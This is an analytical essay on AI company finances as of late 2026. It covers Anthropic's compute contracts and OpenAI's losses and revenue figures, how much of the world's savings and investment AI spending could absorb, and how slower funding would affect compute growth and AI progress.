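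| xAI | $3.1 billion a month | Into 2029 | $37 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | 5 years | $32 billion |
| Google | $114.5 billion | About 7 years | $16 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 10 years | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | About 6.5 years | $7 billion |

Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, two thirds of this amount. But Anthropic could end the xAI agreement in 2027, and the other four contracts would then cost $66 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller suppliers and the interest on Broadcom's leases.

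The payments also start gradually, so Anthropic would have time to react if its growth stopped. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in $288 billion. Its September cash and the money from its listing would add $249 billion before fees. It would owe $452 billion under its contracts. Costs other than compute would come to $96 billion if they stayed at a third of revenue, as in the third quarter without the donation charge. Anthropic would therefore run about $10 billion short near the end of 2030.

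This calculation excludes interest income and the option to leave the xAI agreement, both of which would help Anthropic. It also excludes $150–175 billion of expected payments that have no fixed amount, some of which are due before 2031. Still, Anthropic could survive several years of zero growth.

To pay for the same contracts from revenue alone, Anthropic would need revenue to grow by about 9% a quarter, or 41% a year, reaching about $290 billion a year by the end of 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* similarly concluded that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments.

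Early this year, Amodei said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for revenue to grow 10x a year and revenue grew only 5x, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic has since raised more than $180 billion, which makes a sudden bankruptcy much less likely. It can draw up to $77 billion more in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and has a $15 billion credit line from banks. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may need to raise money sooner than it expected.

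### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI reportedly told investors on 10 November that its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

Interfax-Ukraine reported that the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding it gives a loss of $13.5 billion, which matches the larger loss in other reports.

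The adjusted figures imply costs of $20.9 billion for the quarter, or $84 billion a year. Investors or savings had to cover the $10.9 billion that revenue did not. SoftBank's $10 billion payment in July covered most of this gap, if the adjusted loss is close to the cash OpenAI used. The $15 billion that OpenAI had raised in its autumn round by mid-November would last about four months at the same rate of loss.

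How much more money OpenAI needs by 2030 depends on how fast its costs and revenue grow. The table starts from annualized third-quarter figures, $40 billion in revenue and $84 billion in adjusted costs, and assumes that both grow smoothly.

| Revenue growth per year | Cost growth per year | Revenue catches up with costs | Losses until then, or until the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2x | June 2028 | $73 billion |
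| 2x | 1.5x | March 2029 | $93 billion |
| 1.5x | 1.25x | August 2030 | $139 billion |
| 2x | 1.75x | February 2032 | $440 billion |

OpenAI could probably raise the sums in the first three rows. It raised more than $73 billion this year, if Nvidia's share of the spring round counts. But all four rows assume that costs grow more slowly than they do now. Costs rose 24% from the second quarter to the third, or 2.4x a year at that rate. Revenue almost tripled in the year to September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. If revenue kept growing 3x a year and costs 2.4x, OpenAI would not break even until late 2029, when its revenue would be about $1.5 trillion a year, so cost growth will almost certainly have to slow before then.

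OpenAI's revenue may not get any closer to its costs in the fourth quarter. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If it stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. If costs rise by another 24%, the adjusted loss will also grow by about a quarter.

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion in the third quarter and had operating expenses of $41 billion, including share-based pay, so revenue covered about two thirds of their costs. At that rate, their combined operating loss is $56 billion a year, about 6% of the $900 billion that they and xAI would need by December 2027 to stay on trend. They would need close to $900 billion only if their costs soon grow much faster than their revenue, or if they start buying chips and data centres on a large scale instead of renting them.

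### Three figures for OpenAI's revenue

Reports this autumn put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, $68–70 billion in late September and about $50 billion in October. The October figure came from documents OpenAI gave its investors, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

The $20 billion difference arose because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not count the full price of cloud partners' sales as revenue. Some investors added these sales to OpenAI's revenue to compare the two companies, and the press reported the result as OpenAI's own figure. A source told CNBC that the $68 billion included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The accounts differ on which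 partners were included, but in both the extra money went to another company, so OpenAI could not spend it.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue supports the lower figure of $50 billion. Revenue was $10 billion over the three months, equivalent to $40 billion a year, so an annual pace of $50 billion by the end of September is consistent with fast growth during the quarter. To reach a pace of $70 billion, monthly sales would have had to rise to 75% above the quarter's average.

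The investors' adjustment probably affected only the September figure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Reportedly Trails Prior Expectations By $20B* says it also produced the August figure of $40 billion, but that matches OpenAI's average pace for the quarter under the company's own method.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI shrinks when both companies count sales through cloud companies the same way. Cloud companies sold 48% of Anthropic's output in the first half of the year. If Anthropic had counted only 20% of those sales as revenue, as OpenAI did before 2026, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $10.4 billion, almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's advantage is therefore mostly in its costs. It nearly broke even while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue, and the accounting method can't explain that difference.

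### How the 2025 forecasts fared

In September 2025 Heninger thought that revenue might reasonably grow 3x a year, but the companies' own projections were lower. If those projections were right, investors would run out before revenue caught up with the capital the companies needed. He concluded that the companies would have to either earn more than they projected or stop tripling the capital they raised.

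| Forecast in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's past growth of 3.2x a year, continued from $12.7 billion in 2025, gives $41 billion in 2026 | About $35 billion (estimated) |
| OpenAI projected $55–60 billion in 2027 | $50 billion a year by the end of September 2026 |
| Anthropic projected $2.2 billion in 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic projected $12 billion in 2027, or $34.5 billion at best | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

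The $35 billion estimate assumes that OpenAI's revenue stays at its November pace for the rest of the year. The estimate is below the old trend, as OpenAI predicted, but revenue growth is slowing less than the company expected.

Heninger's doubts were wrong about Anthropic, whose revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 and will grow at least tenfold in 2026, even if the fourth quarter is no better than the third. Epoch AI's forecast was more accurate. It extrapolated each company's growth since reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue, which was 10x a year for Anthropic and 3.4x for OpenAI, and predicted that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Anthropic did so in the second quarter. Epoch called the method aggressive, and both companies had expected slower growth.

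His doubts look more justified for OpenAI. Soon after his post, he read new OpenAI projections as showing positive cash flow in 2027 instead of 2029. OpenAI is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, so 2027 now looks out of reach, but 2029 is still possible if its costs grow more slowly.

The reader who replied to Heninger expected the companies to spend whatever they could raise, then adjust when growth slowed. Anthropic has so far done the opposite. It raised $65 billion in May, but in the third quarter it spent only what it earned. OpenAI's losses fit the reader's description better. Both companies would probably struggle to adjust if growth slowed, because their compute contracts fix a large part of their spending for years.

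The same reader expected revenue to reach a soft limit of about $100 billion a year unless models became much better. One way to earn that much was to sell an assistant to five million well-paid professionals at $20,000 a year each, and another was to make money from free users. An OpenAI investor had suggested that earning $5 a month from each of two billion users would bring in $120 billion a year.

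OpenAI is still some way from replacing new investment with revenue. It has about 100 million paying users, 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, so its annualised revenue of $50 billion, including what businesses pay, is about $3.50 per user per month. At $5 per user per month, today's users would bring in $71 billion a year.

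The reader's limit is untested because neither company has reached $100 billion on its own. It also applied only if models did not improve much, and they have improved a great deal since September 2025. Anthropic's slowdown began at about $50 billion a year, earlier than the limit would suggest, but a single slow quarter could have other causes.

### Customers, prices and slower growth

Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, supplied roughly $8 billion, or about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of the five would cost about 5% of revenue on average, which Anthropic could afford. It depends much more heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of its revenue in 2023 and now supply nearly half. All three sell competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and terms.

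Existing customers have also driven much of the growth. A group that spent $100 on Claude a year ago now spends about $900, according to The Indian Express. Such customers can increase their spending quickly, but they can't increase it ninefold every year.

Some of the demand for Claude may also be temporary because it comes from other developers who pay for Claude's answers and use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation but has not said how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

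Prices are falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, as Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or 5% of its second-quarter sales, Nolan reported. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks (1 / 0.6 = 1.67) for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. Anthropic says it kept its profit margins because the new model is also cheaper to run, so a price cut does less harm to its cash than to its sales.

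Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products may be close to saturation. Anthropic says a shortage of compute has held back its sales. It paid high prices for short-term capacity, which a company with weak demand would be unlikely to do. But at least two thirds of its compute in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use, so it could have served more customers by doing less research. thezvi gives a third cause, which is that users disliked several of Anthropic's models this year while OpenAI's improved. He expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5.

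Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% a quarter is still far above the 9% it needs to pay for its signed contracts, but only slightly above what continued scaling would require. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, or 41% a quarter, and revenue has to grow at least as fast to keep covering it. If revenue growth slowed to 20% a quarter, Anthropic could pay for everything it has already signed, but it could only double its compute spending each year without raising new capital or drawing on its savings.

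## How much the world economy could invest

Anthropic can pay for more compute out of revenue only while its customers can afford to spend more on Claude. Whether the money comes from revenue, loans or share sales determines who pays for AI, but people still have to make the chips and build the data centres, and they can't build anything else in the meantime. The world's annual output therefore limits AI spending long before its total wealth does.

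### Why world wealth is a poor ceiling

The largest pool of money Jeffrey Heninger considered in *Trends in economic inputs to AI* was the world's wealth, about $500 trillion. The capital raised by AI companies would pass that amount by July 2033. Newer estimates of the world's wealth are higher. The McKinsey Global Institute puts household wealth at $570 trillion in 2025. The figures in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to $518 trillion for 56 markets, which UBS thinks hold over 92% of the world's wealth. That implies a world total of up to $563 trillion.

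Hardly any of this wealth could be spent on chips. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *The rise and rise of the global balance sheet*, homes and the land under them made up 46% of net worth in ten large economies in 2020, and other buildings and their land another 23%. Only about a fifth was in assets such as machinery, infrastructure, software and mineral reserves.

Shares and bonds don't add to the world's total wealth. A Microsoft share is an asset to its holder and a claim on Microsoft, so the two cancel out for the world as a whole. McKinsey counts almost $1.8 quadrillion of assets worldwide, of which only $620 trillion are real assets.

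Selling an asset, like selling a stock, only changes who owns it. If a couple sells a house to buy Anthropic shares, the buyer of the house has to use their own savings or borrow someone else's, and the world has no more chip factories or electricians than before.

Wealth can also rise without new investment. Household wealth grew by $40 trillion in 2025, but only 20% of that, about $8 trillion, came from net new investment in things like buildings, equipment and intellectual property, according to Axios' *The world is richer than ever* (2026). The rest came from inflation and higher prices for existing assets.

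### What the world invests each year

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Heninger's figure of $111 trillion matches world GDP in 2024. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, which would bring the total to about $118 trillion before counting inflation. The calculations below use $120 trillion for 2026.

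The world consumes about three quarters of its output and invests roughly 26%, or $31 trillion, in new buildings, machines, roads, software and stocks of goods. A single country can invest more than it saves by borrowing from abroad, but total world investment must equal total world saving, which is the part of income that people, companies and governments don't consume.

Most of the $31 trillion replaces things that wear out. If McKinsey's $8 trillion is a fair guide, only about a quarter adds to what the world already has. Much of the total is also out of reach for American AI companies, because China accounts for about a quarter of world investment and its government restricts how much capital can leave the country.

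In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that yearly capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion during the year, or almost 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP. The table compares $1 trillion with approximate totals for 2026.

| | Yearly total | AI spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | $120 trillion | 0.8% |
| World investment | $31 trillion | 3% |
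| US GDP | $32 trillion | 3% |
| US investment, including government | $7 trillion | 14% |

The last two shares overstate investment within the US, because companies spend part of the $1 trillion abroad. Recent spending is broadly consistent with the total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested at an annual rate of $920 billion in the third quarter, although not all of that went to AI.

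### If AI spending doubled every year

Epoch warned that AI developers could not keep quadrupling their compute for long without enormous economic change. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the rest of the industry while other companies still use most of the world's compute, but after that their growth depends on how fast the world's total compute grows. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so doubling a budget over a year buys 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as much new compute. To buy four times as much, spending would have to grow 3.1x a year.

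The next table doubles AI spending from Epoch's starting point of $1 trillion in 2027. It assumes that world GDP grows 3.4% a year, the IMF's forecast for 2027, and that the world keeps investing 26% of GDP. The figures exclude inflation.

| Year | AI spending | Share of world GDP | Share of world investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 1.6% | 6% |
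| 2029 | $4 trillion | 3.0% | 12% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 5.8% | 22% |
| 2031 | $16 trillion | 11% | 43% |
| 2032 | $32 trillion | 22% | 84% |

In 2032 AI would cost more than the world now invests in total. The $8 trillion it would cost in 2030 already equals all the net investment that McKinsey found in 2025, so the world would have to save more or stop adding to its stock of homes, roads and factories.

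One more doubling, in 2033, would take AI spending to 42% of world GDP. The US spent around 40% of its GDP on the Second World War at the peak, but it had rationing, price controls and the power to order factories to change what they made.

The starting point may be too low, though it matters much less than the growth rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the five largest data centre operators alone would spend over $1 trillion in 2027, and analysts' forecasts for them now total $1.13 trillion.

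| Growth in AI spending per year | Growth in new compute per year | Year AI spending reaches $31 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x, the recent trend at the five companies | 2.2x | 2034 |
| 2x | 2.6x | 2032 |
| 3.1x | 4x | 2031 (just short of it in 2030) |

### Railways and telecoms

Two earlier investment booms show what share of its output a country has been willing to invest in one technology. The shares below are approximate.

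| | Peak share of GDP | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7% in 1847 | About 1844 to 1850 | Tight credit and poor returns |
| US telecoms | 1.2% in 2000 | About 1996 to 2001 | Too much capacity and too much debt |
| AI (world spending against US GDP) | 3% so far | Since 2023 | |

British railway companies sold shares for a small deposit, often 10% of the price, and collected the rest in instalments as they built. Investors signed up for many lines at once in 1845 and owed much of the money in 1847. By then a bad harvest had forced Britain to pay for imported grain with gold, and the Bank of England raised its lending rate to 8%. Shareholders sold some railway shares to pay the instalments on others. Share prices fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many lines that Parliament had approved. Even so, the railway network more than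 doubled in those five years.

The railway investors had committed to more than they could easily pay, much as AI companies have now signed long contracts for compute. But the tracks lasted for decades, while chips need replacing every few years.

The telecoms boom followed a 1996 law that opened the American telephone market to competition. New operators borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, assuming that internet traffic was growing several times faster than it was. Prices collapsed when customers used only a small part of the cable. Stock prices fell from March 2000, the operator WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry's capital spending had roughly halved by 2003.

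Investors in both countries stopped paying because credit became expensive or customers failed to appear, not because savings ran out. Spending had reached 7% of GDP in Britain and 1.2% in the other country. AI spending could end the same way, well before it reached a quarter of world investment. If it kept doubling, it would approach the British peak in 2030, but the whole world, rather than one rich country, would have to spend 6% of its output on one technology.

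### Signs of strain

If AI companies want to invest another $1 trillion and world saving doesn't rise first, they compete with other borrowers for the same savings, and interest rates rise until some people save more and others cancel projects. Homebuilders and smaller companies usually cancel first because interest makes up a large part of their costs. Governments rarely borrow less when rates rise, and their debt is already close to 100% of world GDP.

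A single country can also draw on foreign savings. The US already invests more than it saves and covers the difference, close to 4% of its GDP in recent years, with money from abroad. When an American company buys servers from Taiwan, the seller receives dollars. If it uses them to buy US bonds or shares, Taiwanese savings have in effect paid for the servers.

Interest rates have risen in 2026. In its October outlook, the IMF said that demand for AI was adding to inflation and financial fragility, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. This is because data centres use the same capital goods, land, energy and skilled workers as other projects, and AI has not yet raised productivity widely enough to offset the extra demand, according to a report on the same outlook in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*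 (2026).

However, the war with Iran is a simpler explanation for much of the inflation. The IMF assumes in its forecasts that oil will cost nearly 41% more this year, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026). Large government deficits also push up bond yields, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from AI.

US investment outside AI stagnated or shrank in 2025, while AI added about one percentage point to total investment growth, according to PIMCO's *The economics of AI scale*. PIMCO manages bond funds and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this. US venture funding for companies outside AI has also been flat, at around $100 billion a year since 2023. AI may have pushed out some other projects, but high interest rates could have held them back anyway.

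The evidence that the US draws on foreign savings and factories is stronger. PIMCO found that US imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data centre buildings rose by only about $16 billion. Business Standard reported that almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that these imports offset AI's boost to US growth, since GDP counts only domestic production.

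The supplying countries now depend on American AI spending. On 13 October, the day the IMF published its outlook, South Korea's main stock index fell 5.5% as investors across Asia sold AI shares.

So far the strain is modest, as one would expect when AI accounts for 3% of world investment. According to The Korea Times, the IMF assumes in its outlook that the boom in AI demand will moderate. The IMF does not forecast what would happen if spending kept doubling.

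### Could AI pay for its own growth?

All these limits apply if the world economy keeps growing at about its usual rate. Some economists think AI could raise output so much that the world could afford to invest far more in it.

Investment usually has diminishing returns. A factory that buys a second machine for each worker gets less from it than from the first, because nobody is free to operate it. *Eureka all day long* describes how AI could change this if machines can also do the workers' jobs. A company could then expand by adding machines, energy and buildings, and use the profits to add more. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

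Growth models can put numbers on the idea. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, divides the economy into many tasks and links three steps:

1. Investment buys more compute, and research makes chips and software more efficient.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks.
3. Output rises, so people can consume more and invest more in AI.

The loop takes time because GATE makes it costly to expand investment quickly, and because tasks that only humans can do limit output until AI can do them. With GATE's default settings, growth still rises far above any historical rate, and investors put much more into AI than they do now. This result depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that enough compute and better software can eventually automate nearly any task.

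Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* uses a model to estimate what growth would justify the largest data centre operators' spending. In the model, there are up to two further jumps in productivity around 2029 and 2030, and average growth rises from 2% to 7% a year. Safe interest rates rise by half a percentage point, and the extra return that shareholders demand rises by three points.

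The model assumes that AI companies have accurate expectations, which investors in the telecoms boom did not. It also assumes an open economy, in which a country can borrow as much as it likes without raising the return that lenders require. That is reasonable for a small country but not for the whole world, which has nobody else to borrow from. The model therefore leaves out the limit that matters most here, which is that lenders would require higher returns as the world invested more.

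Even 7% GDP growth would not let AI spending keep doubling for much longer. The table repeats the doubling example with faster growth from 2030.

| World GDP growth from 2030 | AI's share of world GDP in 2032 | Year the share reaches 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% a year | 22% | 2033 |
| 7% a year | 20% | 2033 |
| 30% a year | 11% | 2034 |

If the world economy grew 30% a year, about ten times its normal rate, that would delay the point at which AI takes up all the investment the economy can afford by only one year. After that, spending on AI can grow only as fast as the economy, unless people are willing to consume less. For spending to keep doubling every year, the economy would have to double every year too.

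The owners of the data centres would also need to earn their money back. If the equipment lasts five years and the owners need a 10% return, each dollar invested has to bring in about 26 cents a year. By 2033 they would need about $16 trillion a year, or 11% of world GDP, to cover what they spent from 2028 to 2032.

Forecasts of AI's economic effect are mostly far lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would add no more than 1–2% to world GDP over a decade, according to *Eureka all day long*. He assumed that AI could do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than workers, partly on the basis of research from 2023. AI has improved a great deal since, so his estimate is probably too low. The IMF's optimistic scenario, with more AI investment and earlier productivity gains than in its main forecast, adds 0.6% to world GDP by 2029, 中国证券报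 reported. That is about $0.8 trillion a year, roughly what the owners would need to earn in 2029 on their spending from the previous two years. It would not cover the $4 trillion they would spend in 2029 itself. (The main forecast may already include some gains from AI, so 0.6% is not AI's whole contribution.)

However, the economy doesn't need to grow by as much as AI companies earn. A company that replaces $100,000 of wages with $40,000 of AI gives the AI developer $40,000 of revenue even if the company produces no more than before. The $16 trillion could come partly from what employers now pay workers. But if people lost wages faster than they gained from cheaper products or rising profits, they would buy less, and AI companies' customers would have less to spend.

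Falling prices are another obstacle. Economists quoted in the Import AI newsletter *AI oversight is difficult* argue that AI revenue grows only moderately in money terms because the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as output rises. AI could then make people much better off without earning enough to pay for the next data centre. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic counts against this argument for now, since it has multiplied despite price cuts. Customers have used the savings to buy more and better AI, but the two companies' combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world GDP.

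## What slower funding would do to compute growth and AI progress

If investors and customers supplied less money than AI companies now need, the companies would keep buying chips, but more slowly. How much this would slow AI progress depends on how much compute each dollar buys and how heavily progress relies on compute.

### Converting money into compute

The amount of new compute a company can buy grows each year by this factor:

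growth in compute = growth in spending × improvement in compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimated the improvement by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Without the adjustment it rose 45% a year, which is the better rate to use here because companies don't adjust their spending figures for inflation. The table also shows the older long-run rate of 30%.

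| Growth in spending per year | Compute growth if chips improve 30% a year | Compute growth if chips improve 45% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.2x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 2.6x | 2.9x |
| 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.9x |

Two other pairs of trends support the 45% rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5x a year and training costs grow 3.5x, which implies that compute per dollar improves 43% a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, while the largest data centre operators have increased their capital spending about 1.7x a year, which implies 47%.

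Performance per dollar improves in bursts, though. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A cut in funding would therefore slow compute growth less in a year when a new generation of chips arrives.

The formula also works better for companies that buy chips than for companies that rent them. Rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a company quadrupled its spending but paid 30% more for each hour on the same chips, it would get 3.1 times as much compute, not 5.8 times.

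### How compute could keep growing with less new money

New chips add to the ones already running, so total compute keeps growing even if spending stops growing. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, two thirds of them that year. If sales grew 2.5x in 2026, the total would reach about 53 million. The table assumes that spending then stays at its 2026 level, chips improve 45% a year and no chips wear out.

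| Year | New compute (H100-equivalents) | Total compute | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 48 million | 102 million | 1.9x |
| 2028 | 70 million | 172 million | 1.7x |
| 2029 | 102 million | 273 million | 1.6x |

Compute would still grow fivefold in three years, but that would be a sharp slowdown for the leading companies. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

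Developers could soften the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's compute. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of how much compute the five largest developers used in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running by then.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world compute |
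|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The 16 million figure is based on a delay of about three months between a chip's sale and when it starts running. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million chips would have been running, and the five developers would have used 51% of them. In May, Epoch AI thought their share was probably under half, but it may be only slightly under.

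If the five quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use all of it by spring 2029. They would have to slow down before then, because banks, advertisers, universities and other AI developers also need chips.

Taking over existing compute saves money for the industry more than for the developer, which still has to pay for it. For example, Anthropic agreed this spring to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody had to buy new chips, but Anthropic pays rent, and xAI lost as much compute as Anthropic gained. Google and Meta have an easier option because they can move chips they already own from advertising or cloud customers to their AI laboratories. They would lose revenue but would not need to raise money.

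Developers can also keep increasing the compute used for final training by giving it a larger share of their total. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. Suppose final training takes a tenth of a company's research compute, and the company's spending doubles each year, so its compute grows 2.9x a year. It could still increase final training compute 5x a year by giving final training 17% of the total after one year, 30% after two and 51% after three. It would then run fewer experiments than it otherwise would, and so probably find fewer ways to improve its models.

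Cheaper chips would also help companies buy more compute with less money. Epoch AI estimates that, per dollar, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the peak performance of Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times. But these estimates use Google's and Amazon's manufacturing costs, and an AI company that rents the chips also pays the owner's profit margin. A company can gain from switching only once, and Anthropic already uses both TPUs and Trainium.

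Newer chips have improved more at serving customers than in peak performance. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks for a user, grew 4.6x in a year while computing power grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's measure of agent capacity accounts for the chips' memory and the connections between them. If a company can serve its customers with fewer chips, it can use the rest for research.

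Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this gain at about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2x to 37x. Algorithms would improve more slowly, though, if companies could afford fewer experiments.

### Whether money is the limit now

A shortage of chips has probably limited AI companies more than a lack of money this year. Chip rental prices have risen, as they would if companies were competing for the available supply. If a lack of money were the tighter limit, companies would leave chips unrented and prices would fall.

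*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* supports the opposite view with comments from a panel of executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. The Information published the article as partner content rather than news. It cites a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion. Charles Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, complained that lenders overestimate how quickly chips lose value and assume that only a few large companies want to rent them.

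The panellists' remarks are weaker evidence than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said money would always be available to build for customers with strong credit ratings. Fisher said the difficulty could be "more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build while demand can appear much faster. All three companies would benefit from cheaper loans. They are smaller and riskier borrowers than Amazon or Google, so a lack of money may well limit them without limiting the industry.

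Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion in August. Lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centres for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when the programme began. The total included the $34.5 billion chip loan and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites for Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

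Broadcom or Google backs most of that debt, which shows that lenders trust the suppliers at least as much as they trust Anthropic. Only $4.5 billion of the chip loan, about 9% of the total debt, clearly has no such backing. Broadcom and two of the lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity the same way by 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would cost at least $760 billion, which suppliers could not guarantee as easily as a $30 billion loan.

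Anthropic's claim to be short of compute is credible, because it paid high prices for extra capacity while holding more than $130 billion. But part of the shortage came from its own choices. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand, and Dario Amodei had said the company was spending somewhat less than some rivals. A company that orders capacity too late can have to wait for it even with plenty of money.

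The shortage extends beyond Anthropic. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record capital spending. Chip factories could not simply produce more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor.

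Data centres need electricity as well as chips, and sites with permits and a large power connection are scarce. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Money can shorten the wait, as when xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, but it can't overcome every shortage at once.

In 2027, OpenAI is more likely to run short of money, given its losses and its undersold autumn round, while Anthropic is more likely to run short of computing hardware.

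### Pauses made for safety

AI companies can also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model until January. A pause like this affects compute growth much less than a shortage of money does.

Anthropic keeps its chips and contracts during the delay and still has to pay for most of them. Its compute costs about $3.3 billion a month at its third-quarter rate. It can use some of the idle capacity to serve customers, which might raise its revenue for a while. When training resumes, Anthropic will have at least as much compute as before, so a pause of two months should delay later models by about two months.

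A shortage of money would first reduce new orders for compute. Large sites take about two years to build, so a company that stopped signing contracts today could still receive more compute in 2027 and 2028. The effects would be hard to see at first and would then grow every year. If a company pauses training, whether it is still ordering capacity can help show if a lack of money is the reason.

A long enough pause could leave a company short of money. If it kept paying for unused compute while its competitors released better models, it would lose customers, and investors might stop covering its losses.

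### What would be cut first

A company with less money would probably protect the compute that serves customers, because it brings in revenue. Research would then slow more than total compute.

Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers. If its spending grows 1.3x in a year, its total compute rises 1.9x, to about 189 units. If customer demand grows 2.9x, serving it takes 116 units and leaves 73 for research, only 1.2x the original amount. The company could raise prices to hold down demand, but that would give customers a reason to switch to a competitor.

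Forecasts that treat all of a company's compute as one quantity may therefore underestimate how much a funding slowdown would delay better models. But revenue from customers would help pay for research in later years.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

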